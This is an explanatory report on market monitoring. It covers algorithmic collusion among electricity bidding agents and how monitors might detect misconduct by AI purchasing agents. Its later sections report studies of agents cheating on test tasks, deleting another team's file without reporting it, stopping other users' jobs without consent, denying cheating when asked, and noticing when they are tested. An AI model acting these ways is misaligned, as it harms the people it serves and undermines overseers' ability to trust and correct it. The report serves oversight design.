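The programs in Australia had human designers and clients with contracts, so their bids are hard to explain from outside. In a simulation, researchers can control what the agents know and interfere with them directly. In *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026) simulated a small market with four power plants, each run by an agent that learned by trial and error. The agents competed in 100,000 auctions. After each one, an agent saw its own sales and profit and the prices across the grid, but not its rivals' offers. It then chose how steeply to raise its price as it sold more power.

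The researchers ran 18 versions of the market, with different levels of demand, different gaps between the plants' costs, and with or without limits on the power lines. Prices were well above the competitive level when line limits applied. That alone says nothing about tacit collusion, because a plant behind a full line can charge a high price without any help from its rivals. They therefore picked the three most suspicious versions and applied three further tests:

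- **Punishment.** They forced one agent to pursue the largest immediate profit. Under tacit collusion, the others should cut their prices until the deviation stops paying, then return to the old level.
- **Short-sightedness.** They retrained the agents with almost no memory and little weight on future profit. Collusion should then become harder to learn, because it depends on remembering who deviated and caring about what happens next.
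- **Temptation.** They let each agent in turn switch to its most profitable offer. Under tacit collusion, the first to switch should gain at first and end up worse off once everyone has responded.

Although nobody had told any of the agents to collude, their behavior fit the pattern of tacit collusion in two of the three versions. Both had low demand, with 157 MW of capacity available to serve 66 MW. In the third, rivals did not punish the deviating agent, and the researchers attributed the high prices to market power.

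The second test gave a weaker result than this summary suggests. The researchers had expected short-sighted agents to lower their prices, but the agents did not do so consistently. The researchers counted the test as positive because the agents stopped punishing deviations, but an agent with almost no memory has little ability to punish anyone. The training method is also a problem, because the part of each program that judged its choices could use information about the whole market, including what rivals were doing. Competing companies would not normally share that information, though a vendor that served all of them might have it.

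The result shows that tacit collusion can arise in such a market, but not how often it does, because the researchers chose the three cases for looking suspicious and did not apply the behavioral tests to the other 15. *Exploring market power using deep reinforcement learning for intelligent bidding strategies* (Kell, Forshaw and McGough, 2020) describes an older, related simulation of the British market. Prices rose by about 25% once a learning bidder controlled more than about 11% of capacity. That bidder was one company, or a group that the researchers had already joined together, so the simulation measured market power, not whether separate agents learn to cooperate.

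### Screens for coordination

Tests of single offers are poorly suited to finding any of this. The average price increase in Australia was $2.70, while New England's general impact test allows increases of up to $100. Tacit collusion could also raise the reference levels used to judge offers, since in New England these are often based on a plant's own past offers. If several owners of $40 plants asked for $55 and sold at that price for three months, their reference levels could rise to $55, and the conduct test would then accept offers of up to $155.

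A monitor would have to compare companies' offers with each other, and the studies above suggest several ways to do so. Searching for missed profits is probably the most informative, since a competing company should not keep turning them down. The search needs a good estimate of costs and a copy of the auction software, and market monitors usually have access to both. A contract that the monitor doesn't know about could still make an innocent company look guilty.

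Reactions to rivals are easier to check. In Alberta, the useful clue was the delay between a rival's offer and the response, because gas prices and weather affect everyone at once and would not produce the same lag. Punishment is harder to observe because a monitor can't order a plant to undercut its rivals. It could look for natural experiments, such as a new plant entering the market with low offers, and see whether the others briefly cut their prices and then raised them again. It could also ask a vendor for a copy of its software and force one bidder to undercut the others in a simulation.

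Monitors should change how they count competitors when companies share a bidding software vendor. In the earlier example of PJM's three pivotal supplier test, twelve companies with 100 MW each passed with a score of 1.29 when demand was 700 MW. Suppose six of them use the same bidding software and the monitor counts them as one supplier with 600 MW. Removing that group and two other companies leaves 400 MW, so the score falls to 0.57 and every company fails. Capping offers because of such a failure would be too strict, given that Eschenbaum found no effect at low shares. The failure would work better as a reason to look more closely.

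To do this, a monitor has to know which plant owners use which software. Eschenbaum had to piece the list together from public sources and could not see when owners switched. New York's tariff already entitles the grid operator to see agreements that let one company set the offers of another company's plant. It is debatable whether a software contract counts as one, and a rule requiring owners to name their software vendor would be simpler.

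### What regulators have said and what the law covers

Of the authorities in these studies, Australia's have addressed bidding algorithms most explicitly. In its 2024 paper, the Australian Energy Market Commission's staff warned that the market was increasingly vulnerable to algorithmic collusion, and that more information and better algorithms could make coordination easier to sustain. They also wanted to preserve the efficiency gains from AI. In a 2025 draft review of risks to the power system, the market operator noted that bidding software often changes bids less than an hour before dispatch. The disclosure reform that July then gave the software more information to use.

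Competition law mostly does not prohibit tacit collusion. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and the Supreme Court said in *Brooke Group* (1993) that tacit collusion is not in itself unlawful. European Union law also requires an agreement or a "concerted practice", which involves some contact between competitors. It separately prohibits abuse by companies that dominate a market collectively. It would therefore be hard to prosecute agents or their owners if the agents learned to keep prices high just by reacting to each other.

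A shared vendor may change this, because if competitors knowingly let a vendor set their prices for their joint benefit, a court could treat the arrangement as an agreement, with the vendor as the go-between. The Australian study has no evidence that owners knew of any such arrangement. FERC's rule against manipulation would be an awkward substitute, because when an agent has learned by trial and error, no person may have intended the result.

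Monitors and energy regulators have more latitude than prosecutors. An operator can cap an offer that fails its tests without asking why it was high, and FERC can change rules that produce unreasonable prices even if nobody broke the law. Alberta's regulator did something similar when it ended the trading report without finding that anyone had colluded. The change came almost four years after the monitor's first public complaint, and the companies kept whatever they had earned in the meantime.

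## Detecting abnormal conduct by AI agents

A monitor can estimate the price at which a gas plant should offer its power because every megawatt-hour is the same and most of the cost of producing it is fuel. AI agents choose suppliers, book rooms and write software, and an outsider can rarely calculate the correct result. A monitor would need another definition of normal behavior before it could apply anything like the conduct test to AI agents.

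Four baselines look usable. The list is an inference from the electricity tests and from published proposals for overseeing agents.

| Baseline | What the monitor needs | What it learns | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deployer's authority | Instructions, limits and permissions, plus the agent's actions | Which actions went beyond the limits | Vague instructions; harm to people other than the deployer |
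| Other agents on the same task | Records of many comparable runs | How unusual the agent is | Agents on one model share its faults |
| A replay without the suspect action | A copy of the situation and the same model version | What difference the action made | Random variation; other parties' reactions |
| Market-wide outcomes | Prices, market shares, amount of work completed | Whether something in the market has changed | Many innocent causes and no obvious culprit |

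Suppose a hotel group uses an agent to order linen, soap and light bulbs. The group has approved six suppliers, and the agent must choose the cheapest one that can deliver within five days. It may spend up to $2,000 per order. In three months it places 500 orders, 350 of them with a supplier called Alder. A rival complains that the agent favors Alder.

### What the deployer authorized

Software can check most of the hotel group's limits against the marketplace's records. Each of the 500 orders cost less than $2,000 and went to an approved supplier. To check whether the agent chose the cheapest offer, the monitor needs the developer's log of the offers the agent saw. Suppose the log shows 90 orders in which the agent passed over a cheaper offer that met the deadline, and all 90 went to Alder. An agent that was merely careless would sometimes have overpaid other suppliers too.

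This check works because the hotel group wrote a precise instruction. If it had asked for "good value", the 90 breaches would be matters of opinion. The log leaves out offers the agent never looked at, so if the agent seldom opened the listings of Alder's rivals, its orders could all pass the check.

The limits a deployer sets mainly protect the deployer. If the hotel group owned part of Alder and had told the agent to prefer it, the agent would have followed its instructions, and the rival's complaint would be about the hotel group. JPMorgan's bids in California also stayed within the written limits.

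### What other agents do

Suppose that agents working for similar hotels give Alder 35% of comparable orders, half the share in this case. With 500 independent orders, chance alone would typically move the share by only about two percentage points. The gap could still have a good explanation, such as an Alder warehouse next door to the group's largest hotel, so the monitor has to match the comparison orders by place, product and delivery time.

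Peer comparison fails if the other hotels' agents run on the same model and share its preference for Alder. They would all give Alder about 70% of their orders, and the suspect agent would look normal. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an experiment showing that agents can behave alike in this way. Groups of nine agents had to divide their requests between two resources, A and B, and a group did best with at least six requests to A and two to B. When all nine agents ran on a model called Sol and saw the same number in their prompts, 17 of 24 groups sent every request to A, and each of the other seven sent A no more than two. When the nine agents saw different numbers, A's total share of requests barely changed, but nine groups divided the work well enough to complete all the jobs.

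Statisticians have a formula for how much information correlated observations contain. If the correlation between any two agents' choices is ρ, then n agents are worth about

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With ρ at 0.8, nine agents are worth 9 ÷ 7.4, or about 1.2. A monitor that compared the hotel group's agent with thousands of others on the same model might therefore learn little more than it would from one of them.

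Comparing agents across models helps, but models differ so much that an average may not describe any of them. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that shared a limited computing budget while each worked for a different person. Agents on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other agents' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per trial, compared with 0.59 times for Claude Sonnet 5 and zero for Claude Opus 5. Another AI model judged whether there had been consent, and the researchers did not check its judgments against human ones. If most agents in a market ran on the GPT models, interference would be the norm, and comparing agents with their peers would not flag it.

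Collusion is also harder to establish when agents behave alike. In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) look for AI counterparts to the tools that regulators use against cartels, including the screens that electricity regulators apply to bids. They warn that shared training data and similar designs can make independent agents appear to coordinate. They add that nobody knows what competitive behavior should look like for many new uses of agents.

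New England partly solves this problem by comparing a plant's offers with its past ones. An agent's past behavior is a less reliable guide because its developer can replace the underlying model overnight, but a change in the agent's choices right after an update is still useful evidence. If Alder's share of the group's orders jumped from 35% to 70% in the week of an update, the monitor would have good reason to ask the developer what had changed.

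### Replaying the purchase

As in New England's impact test, the monitor could replace each of the 90 orders with the cheapest offer in the log that met the deadline. If this would have saved an average of $45 per order, the agent cost the group an extra $4,050 in three months. The monitor might reasonably decide this is too little to pursue, unless the same agent works for a thousand other hotels.

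The monitor could also rerun the agent's decision to find out why it chose Alder. Idowu and colleagues suggest replaying events under altered conditions as part of an audit. For one of the 90 orders, the monitor might run the agent 100 times with the original listings and 100 times with the names of Alder and a rival swapped. If Alder's offer wins 70 times under its own name and 40 times under the rival's, the name is affecting the choice. If it wins about 70 times either way, something else is the cause, perhaps text hidden in Alder's listing, which the monitor can test by removing the text and running the agent again.

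The repetition is necessary because an agent may choose differently each time, whereas the auction software should give the same answer to the same offers. In another part of their study, Paliskara and colleagues gave groups of personal assistants a shared task, such as a food order, in which one user had made a specific request. They then reran trials in which the group had ignored the request. With nothing changed, 45.5% of the Opus 5 reruns and 30.3% of the Sonnet 5 reruns honored it. When the ordering system made each agent read its messages before checking out, the figures rose to 73.1% and 62.3%. Someone who reran a single failed trial with the new rule might easily have credited the rule with a success that was due to chance.

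Replaying many agents takes a lot of computation. Running each of the study's 74 published scenarios once, with a separate Opus 5 agent for every user, used about 3.4 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. That averages about 46 million tokens per scenario, so 100 replays of one scenario would use about 4.6 billion. Replaying a single agent's purchase would use far fewer, but it would not show how Alder's rivals would have changed their prices if they had won the orders.

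A replay is also a kind of test, and the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that models increasingly suspect they are being tested. If the agent favors Alder in the replay, that is good evidence of a fault, but a fair choice in the replay is weaker evidence that the agent chose fairly when the order was real.

### Prices and other market-wide outcomes

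A monitor at the marketplace could look for the effects of favoritism without examining any particular agent. Suppose the seller Alder raises its prices by 6% while its rivals' prices stay flat. Alder should lose customers. If its share of all sales instead rises from 30% to 45% in the two months after many deployers adopt a new model, something may be wrong with how agents choose.

This baseline can reveal a fault that all the agents share, which peer comparison would miss, but it does little to help the monitor find the cause of a deviation. Alder might have improved its products, or its main rival might have run out of stock. Outside electricity markets, a monitor will rarely have the cost estimates or the copy of the auction software that would help rule out such explanations.

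Bad results for a group also don't imply that any of its agents misbehaved. Paliskara and colleagues compared giving each user a separate agent with having one agent serve everyone. They used 77 scenarios in four settings: the shared computing budget, a clinic's calendar, group orders and bookings, and a queue of software changes. Separate agents produced worse group results in all four settings, even when they could exchange messages.

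The gap was widest for the computing budget, where 4 to 16 researchers each had an agent and there was too little money for all their jobs. The study scored each group against the most valuable set of jobs that the budget allowed:

| Arrangement | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent for everyone | 64% | 32% |
| Separate agents that can exchange messages | 30% | 12% |
| Separate agents that cannot | 7% | 2% |

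Much of the problem was inaction. As groups grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10%. A monitor that tests actions would have little to test when an agent is idle.

Good outcomes can also hide misconduct. Trials in which agents interfered with other people's jobs usually had better group scores than trials of the same scenario without interference, so a monitor that watched only total output would have counted the interference as an improvement.

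Some of the poor results had simple fixes. In the clinic, stricter booking instructions raised the success rate of the Opus 5 groups from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the 84.3% for a single agent. Giving everyone a separate agent therefore does not inevitably lower the success rate. A monitor that found a similar shortfall would do better to recommend a rule change than to look for an agent to blame.

### How often agents cheat in tests

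To judge how useful any of these checks would be, a monitor needs to know roughly how common misconduct is. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, provides one measure of this for 20 models. Gray Swan gives agents ordinary tasks, records how often they cheat, and publishes the average rate over 25 scenarios.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches its goal in a way that undermines the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up storage shared by several software teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

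OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least often, in 0.8% of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 models in 8.0% to 19.5%. The highest rates were 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Small differences mean little because there were only 25 scenarios. For example, the margin of error for Opus 5.5 extends from 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between the highest and lowest rates is much too large to be due to chance.

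These rates describe Gray Swan's scenarios. An agent that reorders soap may have few opportunities to cheat, so its rate in daily use could be much lower. Rates also depend heavily on how researchers count. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) cites two earlier audits of Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. One found cheating in 0.3% of all logs and the other in 3.4% of successful runs. Kouremetis, who works at the security company Dreadnode, audited 1,518 runs by 22 models and found that 37.1% of successes under ordinary instructions involved cheating. On average, models passed 41.5% of the exercises but only 26.1% without cheating, so the same cheating amounts to 15.4% of all attempts.

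Instructions also changed the cheating rate. Kouremetis's measure of the tendency to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5% when the prompt listed prohibited behavior and threatened failure, although four models cheated more under some of the warnings. A monitor therefore can't assign a cheating rate to a model without knowing what instructions its deployers give it.

User reports don't show how often AI agents misbehave. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified incidents from public posts. An AI classifier rated 40.7% of them negligible and 3.4% severe. The collection is useful for learning what goes wrong, but nobody knows how many runs took place without incident.

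### Why most alerts would be false

Suppose a monitor watches 10 million agent runs a day and one in 10,000 involves misconduct. This rate is an assumption for the sake of the arithmetic. The monitor's detector catches 95% of bad runs and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones:

- 1,000 runs involve misconduct, and the detector flags 950 of them.
- 9,999,000 runs are honest, and the detector flags 99,990 of them.

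The monitor receives 100,940 alerts, and fewer than one in 100 is true. In general,

share of alerts that are true = b × d ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the share of runs that involve misconduct (the base rate), d is the share of those that the detector catches, and f is the share of honest runs that it flags.

If each alert took a person ten minutes to review, the monitor would need about 2,100 full-time reviewers, roughly 70 times the professional staff of Potomac Economics.

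Catching every bad run would add only 50 true alerts, so nearly all the improvement has to come from fewer false alarms. For half the alerts to be true, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about one honest run in 10,500.

The result depends heavily on the base rate. The same detector would be right in 43% of its alerts at Gray Swan's lowest rate, 0.8%, and in more than 99% at a rate of 62.8%. If agent identifiers included the underlying model, a monitor could take alerts about some models more seriously than alerts about others. That would be efficient, but careful deployers of a poorly rated model would face more scrutiny than their own conduct deserved.

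### What a second test adds

A monitor of AI agents could apply two tests in sequence, as New England does with its conduct and impact tests. Suppose the monitor runs the second test on every alert from the first, and this test confirms 90% of the true alerts and clears 98% of the false ones.

| Stage | True alerts | False alerts | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 950 | 99,990 | 0.9% |
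| After the second test | 855 | 2,000 | 30% |
| After a second test that clears only half the false alerts | 855 | 49,995 | 1.7% |

With the better test, about 60 people could review what remains, but the monitor would miss 145 of the 1,000 bad runs instead of 50.

The last row shows what could happen if both tests make the same mistakes. If one AI model flags a message because of its wording and a similar model then checks it, the second may well confirm the flag for the same bad reason. The impact test adds information because it uses other companies' offers, which the conduct test does not use. For AI agents, the detector might look for odd prices in the marketplace's records, and the second test might use the developer's log or a replay.

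Asking the agent would be a poor second test. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models in a UK AI Security Institute study cheated on cybersecurity tasks and that most would not admit it when asked. Unlike a power company, an agent has no duty of candor. A monitor also cannot count on reading an agent's reasoning, which the institute's December report found is becoming less visible.

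AI judges that read the full record are more promising. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents programming problems on which they could cheat, and compared several ways of detecting the cheating. An AI judge was highly effective in clear cases, and hidden extra tests of the code improved detection only slightly. Ambiguous cases are harder, and it will often be unclear whether an agent chose a supplier fairly.

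A monitor can also combine alerts about the same agent. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of orders, an honest agent that places 500 orders should trigger about five false alerts. The hotel group's agent would trigger about 90. Each alert is weak evidence, but chance would almost never produce so many. Combining alerts is probably the best way to investigate favoritism, which may be invisible in a single purchase. The method requires an identifier that stays with the agent across orders. The monitor also has to rule out lasting innocent causes, because a remote hotel that few suppliers serve might trigger dozens of alerts too.

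### Automated overseers

No staff of ordinary size could read 10 million runs a day, so researchers have proposed that AI systems do most of the watching. At Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, describe markets in which AI agents would trade behind controlled barriers that separate them from the wider economy. They give AI systems two jobs in enforcing the rules:

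- An AI judge would decide whether a finished task met the terms of the contract. Software would release the payment only if it did.
- An AI overseer would decide whether an agent had acted maliciously or negligently. Before taking on a high-stakes task, the agent would have to put up a deposit, which it would lose if the overseer found against it.

Certified human overseers would have the power to investigate and intervene. Automatic circuit breakers could slow down individual agents or pause the whole market if, for instance, transactions suddenly surged. Tomašev and colleagues intend this design for a future, larger network of agents and acknowledge that many parts are not fully developed.

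Idowu and colleagues propose overseer agents that watch prices, bids and messages for signs of coordination. These overseers would gain nothing from the trades they watched. A weak signal would lead to closer scrutiny, a stronger one to an audit and perhaps limits on communication, and only strong evidence would lead to penalties.

The base rate in the earlier example supports this gradual approach. If every alert cost an agent its deposit, 99,990 honest runs a day would end in a penalty, whereas delaying a soap order for a minute to run a second test would do little harm.

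Idowu and colleagues also recommend random audits. These would catch few offenders, because auditing 1,000 random runs a day would find one bad run about every ten days. Over a year, however, the 36 or so cases would let the monitor estimate the base rate of misconduct without relying on its detector, provided the auditors could recognize a bad run.

Someone also has to check the overseers. Tomašev and colleagues want independent bodies to supply the AI judges and strict assessments of their performance. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) notes that human reviewers and AI judges can both be unreliable, so it plants opportunities to cheat in test tasks and uses software to detect automatically when an agent takes one. A monitor could run such tasks to see how many known cases of cheating its overseer catches. Measuring false alarms takes more work. To be 95% confident that the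 overseer wrongly flags fewer than one in 10,000 honest runs, the monitor would need to test it on about 30,000 runs known to be honest and get no alerts.

These proposals differ most from electricity monitoring on whether to publish the limits. New England publishes its thresholds, and plant owners can stay just below them. Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to exploit fixed limits too, so they want the conditions that trigger an intervention to change and stay hidden. But deployers would struggle to obey a rule they could not read, or to dispute a penalty under it. A monitor could publish the rule itself, such as that an agent must choose the cheapest offer that meets its instructions, and keep secret only the number of suspicious orders that triggers an investigation.

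## What market monitors do with their findings

A market monitor has to give its findings to someone who can act on them, because it cannot fine a company or change a market rule, and it usually is not allowed to correct an offer before the auction. The market operator corrects offers, FERC punishes violations, and a new rule normally needs both.

| Response | Who decides | When it takes effect | What it takes |
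|---|---|---|---|
| Mitigation | Market operator | Before the auction sets the price | An offer that fails published tests |
| Charge fixed in the tariff | Market operator | After the breach | A breach of a specific rule |
| Penalty and repayment | FERC, and a court if the company refuses to pay | Often years later | Evidence of a violation, plus intent if the charge is manipulation |
| New rule | Operator proposes it, FERC approves it | Weeks to years later | A good argument that the existing rule works badly |

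### Corrections and charges by the market operator

The main advantage of mitigation is speed, because the operator's software corrects an offer before buyers pay for it. The other responses usually come after buyers have paid.

Monitors still influence mitigation through the numbers they supply. Under FERC's rule, these can include reference levels, cost calculations and the location of bottlenecks on the grid. If New England's monitor set a plant's reference level at $60 instead of $40, the plant could ask for $160 instead of $140 before failing the general conduct test. The operator therefore applies a limit that largely depends on the monitor's estimate. An operator may also let its monitor carry out mitigation after the event. Every tariff has to list which tasks belong to the monitor and which to the operator.

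Operators make mistakes in this work. In the year to September 2025, FERC received 153 reports from organizations that had found their own violations, 79 of them from market operators. Because of a software fault, one operator had failed to flag conduct that might have called for mitigation. Others had miscalculated payments or accidentally disclosed a company's information. FERC's staff considered these errors minor and closed the cases, but such errors are a good reason for someone other than the operator to check that mitigation works.

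Operators can also collect charges set in advance in the tariff, which can do more financial damage than a fine from FERC. One generator incurred performance penalties so large that it had to dismiss members of its executive team and ask its owners for more money to avoid bankruptcy. The monitor had referred the generator to FERC over the same conduct, but FERC's staff closed the investigation without a penalty, partly because the generator had already paid so much.

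### Referring a suspected violation

A monitor must send FERC a referral whenever it has "reason to believe" that a market violation has occurred. Market violations include market manipulation, any breach of the tariff or of FERC's rules and orders, and "inappropriate dispatch", which means running plants in a way that raises serious concerns about needless inefficiency. The operator can also commit a market violation, since it gives the plants their instructions.

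A referral moves through these steps:

1. The monitor notices something odd, searches the operator's records and may ask the company to explain.
2. Once it has enough credible information to justify an investigation, it must refer the case immediately. It does not have to prove that anyone broke a rule.
3. It sends a confidential written referral to the head of FERC's enforcement office, with copies to FERC's general counsel and the office that oversees market rules. It may call ahead, but a call does not replace the document.
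4. It stops investigating the suspected violation.
5. FERC's staff look into the referral and decide whether to open a full investigation.

In the referral, the monitor must name the companies involved, give the dates of the conduct and state whether it is continuing. The monitor must also describe what the companies did, which rule they allegedly broke and how this affected the market, with an estimate of the cost if it has one. If the monitor suspects manipulation, it must explain how the scheme distorted prices, market conditions or the rules.

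These requirements make a referral much more useful than a tip that a price looked strange. FERC does not set a length or level of detail, so a referral for a simple case can be short. Monitors can also notify FERC staff informally, including by phone, about behavior that may need investigation. FERC assigns staff to keep in regular contact with each monitor.

Monitors have little discretion about whether to refer a case to FERC. A monitor that believes a violation occurred must refer it, even if the company is cooperative or the sum is small. This protects the monitor from pressure to let a case go, but it also sends FERC some minor cases.

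The duty to stop investigating is unusual, because the monitor often understands the case better than anyone else. If a monitor refers a company to FERC over its March offers, the monitor may no longer question the company about those offers unless FERC or its staff tell it to. The monitor may keep screening the market, and if the company does the same thing in April, that counts as a new violation. The monitor must also answer FERC's questions and pass on anything relevant it learns.

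If the monitor stops asking questions when FERC investigates, the company deals with a single investigator. Further questions from the monitor might reveal what FERC was looking for, or produce answers that conflicted with sworn testimony. But the monitor can do little if FERC is slow, because it can't offer the company a settlement or gather more evidence to strengthen a weak case.

### Referring a flaw in the market rules

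Monitors also have to tell FERC about flaws in the market rules that a tariff change could fix, even if nobody has done anything wrong. They send FERC's office for market rules a description of the flaw, its consequences and the change they recommend, with copies to the enforcement office and the general counsel.

After reporting a flaw, the monitor may keep working on it, but it must update FERC on new evidence, its recommendations to others, and anything the operator has done in response. Letting the monitor continue makes sense because it is not accusing anyone, and public debate about a rule usually improves the rule.

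However, if the monitor believes that publishing a flaw could teach companies to exploit it, the monitor must tell only the operator and FERC, and explain why the information should not go further. Suppose a badly written payment rule lets a 100 MW plant collect an extra $50 per megawatt-hour for eight hours a day. That costs buyers $40,000 a day, or $2.4 million if the rule takes 60 days to fix. If a public report led nine similar plants to do the same from the first day, the cost would be $24 million. Secrecy saves buyers money only until the operator fixes the rule.

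A single finding can involve both a possible violation and a flaw in the rules. In one case, which FERC describes without naming anyone, a market operator ordered some plants to run before the deadline for day-ahead offers. The plants' owners then updated their offers, and the operator used the new offers to calculate their make-whole payments. For example, if a plant's offer was $50 per megawatt-hour when it received the order and the owner later raised it to $70, the payment at a market price of $40 would be $30 per megawatt-hour instead of $10. The monitor believed that using the new offers broke the tariff and referred the operator.

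FERC's staff interviewed both sides and checked the plants' costs. The staff found that the operator had acted to keep the grid reliable and that the owners had raised their offers only to reflect their costs, and closed the referral without a full investigation. By then the operator had started consulting its members on the problem, and it told the staff it planned to propose new rules. The monitor did not win its argument about the tariff, but it probably helped get the rule reconsidered.

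If FERC's investigators find a vague or ambiguous rule during a case, they too can report it to senior staff elsewhere in the agency, even when they drop the case against the company.

### How often referrals lead to action

Monitors sent FERC 22 referrals in the year to September 2025. At least 19 concerned possible tariff violations and at least 11 concerned possible manipulation, so at least eight concerned both. FERC opened investigations based on 16 of the referrals within the year and closed only one without an investigation, so it was presumably still considering at least five when the year ended.

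FERC opened 24 investigations in that period, and about two-thirds of them probably came from monitors. The other main source is FERC's own surveillance staff, who set up screens for particular activities, look more closely when something triggers one, and may then contact the company (Skucas 2026, *What 2025 Enforcement Actions Show About FERC's Priorities*). This process narrowed the staff's 1,920 electricity reviews that year to 10 referrals. They closed 21 deeper inquiries without a referral.

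The monitors' 16 out of 22 isn't comparable to the surveillance staff's 10 out of 1,920, because the monitors' figure includes only cases they had decided to refer. A fairer comparison would also need a count of the odd offers they looked at and dismissed.

Most of FERC's investigations end without a penalty. In the same year, FERC closed 17 without action and settled 11. It describes 16 of the 17 closed cases. Twelve of those began with a market monitor, three with its surveillance staff and one with the division that oversees hydroelectric dams.

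In at least some of these 12 cases, the monitor had found a real problem, even though nobody paid a penalty to FERC. In eight of them, FERC's staff mainly lacked evidence of a serious or deliberate violation. In the other four, they used their discretion to stop. One generator had misreported its breakdowns in December 2022 but paid charges that removed all its gains, corrected its records and improved its reporting. Another had followed the market operator's instructions to record an outage in a way it believed was wrong.

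Companies also do much better if they report a violation before someone else does. According to Skucas, none of FERC's public settlements in 2025 arose from a company's own report. FERC has closed the vast majority of such reports without further action, usually because there was little harm or the company had remedied it. A monitor that is likely to notice a violation therefore gives companies a reason to report it themselves, and the referral statistics do not measure this benefit.

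### Stronghold's Bitcoin plant

A referral can lead to a settlement, as it did for Stronghold Digital Mining, which held back power in PJM for its own cryptocurrency mining. Stronghold and an affiliate owned an 85 MW plant in northwestern Pennsylvania that burned coal refuse. Their Bitcoin mine stood next to the plant, on the plant's side of the electricity meter, so it could use the plant's power without buying it from the grid.

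The plant was also earning capacity payments from PJM. In return, its owners had to offer all of its available output in PJM's energy markets. From June 2021 to May 2022, they regularly offered less. They submitted technical limits with their offers that understated what the plant could do, and kept enough power for the mine.

Suppose the plant could produce 80 MW on a given day and the mine needed 30 MW. The owners would tell PJM that the plant could produce only 50 MW. PJM's customers had paid to have all 80 MW available, but PJM could call on only 50. This might make no difference when supply was ample, but during a shortage PJM would have to replace the missing 30 MW with more expensive power, if it could find any.

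After PJM's monitor referred the case, FERC's investigators took over, and FERC approved a settlement on January 30, 2025. The companies paid $1.42 million, slightly more than half of it as a penalty to the US Treasury and the rest to PJM. They also accepted two years of compliance monitoring, which FERC's staff could extend to three.

The settlement came two years and eight months after the conduct ended, even though the case was simpler than many. The owners had a clear duty to offer the power, and because FERC did not accuse them of manipulation, investigators did not have to prove that the owners intended to move the market price. The monitor received none of the money, so it had no direct financial reason to exaggerate the case.

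Three other settlements that year began with referrals from monitors. GenOn had failed to offer capacity in PJM, and Sonoran West had misreported the state of its batteries in California. Cordova Energy was still offering reduced output from its plant weeks after finishing the maintenance that justified the reduction. It paid a penalty of $370,000 and returned nearly $2 million.

The four settlements totaled about $8.2 million, or 22% of the $36.6 million that FERC obtained from all 11 settled investigations. That is modest for a year's work by monitors and investigators across several regions, but penalties are a poor measure of a monitor's value. They leave out the inflated offers that mitigation corrected and the violations that companies avoided because they expected someone to notice.

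### From a referral to a payment

If FERC's investigators believe a violation deserves a penalty, they give the company their preliminary findings and let it respond. They may then change their conclusions or try to negotiate a settlement. If settlement talks fail, the company gets another chance to respond before the investigators ask FERC's commissioners to open a public case. From then on, the investigators are a party to the case and may not privately advise the commissioners who decide it.

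The commissioners can impose a penalty, but if the company refuses to pay in an electricity case, FERC has to sue in federal court, which can examine the facts and the law afresh.

Enforcement can take so long that little money is left to collect. In 2015, FERC ordered the trading firm Powhatan Energy Fund to pay a $16.8 million penalty and return about $3.5 million for sham trades in PJM in the summer of 2010. Powhatan fought the case for years and then went bankrupt. In 2023, FERC won the first final judgment that a federal district court had issued against a company FERC had found guilty of market manipulation. FERC now expects to receive about $25,000 from the bankruptcy.

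A much larger case began with referrals from the monitors for PJM and the Midcontinent ISO. National Law Review's *FERC Imposes $1.1 Billion Penalty for Alleged ‘Brazen’ Capacity Market Fraud* (2026) reports that FERC opened an investigation of American Efficient and its affiliates in May 2021. The companies had collected capacity payments for a program that supposedly reduced electricity use. FERC concluded that the program was worthless. In April 2026, it ordered the companies to pay a $722 million penalty and return nearly $410 million.

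When FERC formally accused American Efficient in December 2024, it proposed the same penalty but only about $253 million in repayments. That proposal did not quantify payments from PJM after April 2024, which probably explains much of the increase. A referral does not stop a company from collecting money while investigators build their case.

American Efficient has also challenged FERC's power to impose penalties at all. It relies on *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that the US securities regulator could not use its own judges to impose penalties for fraud, because the accused had a right to a jury. In November 2025, a federal court refused to block FERC's case. As Skucas explains, the court reasoned that FERC could not force American Efficient to pay without a full jury trial. If a higher court disagreed, monitors could still send referrals, but FERC would have to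 find another way to punish the companies they refer.

### Whether companies should see the referral

Companies under investigation complain that FERC does not show them the monitor's referral. They may have to answer questions for months without knowing exactly what the monitor alleged or how it calculated the harm.

The monitor might refer the owner of the gas plant that asked for $90 per megawatt-hour on a cold morning after assuming too low a gas price. If the owner saw the calculation, it could correct the error in a day by sending an invoice. Otherwise, it might spend a great deal on lawyers and produce thousands of documents before anyone found the mistake. The low standard of proof strengthens this complaint, since monitors have to refer cases before they are certain.

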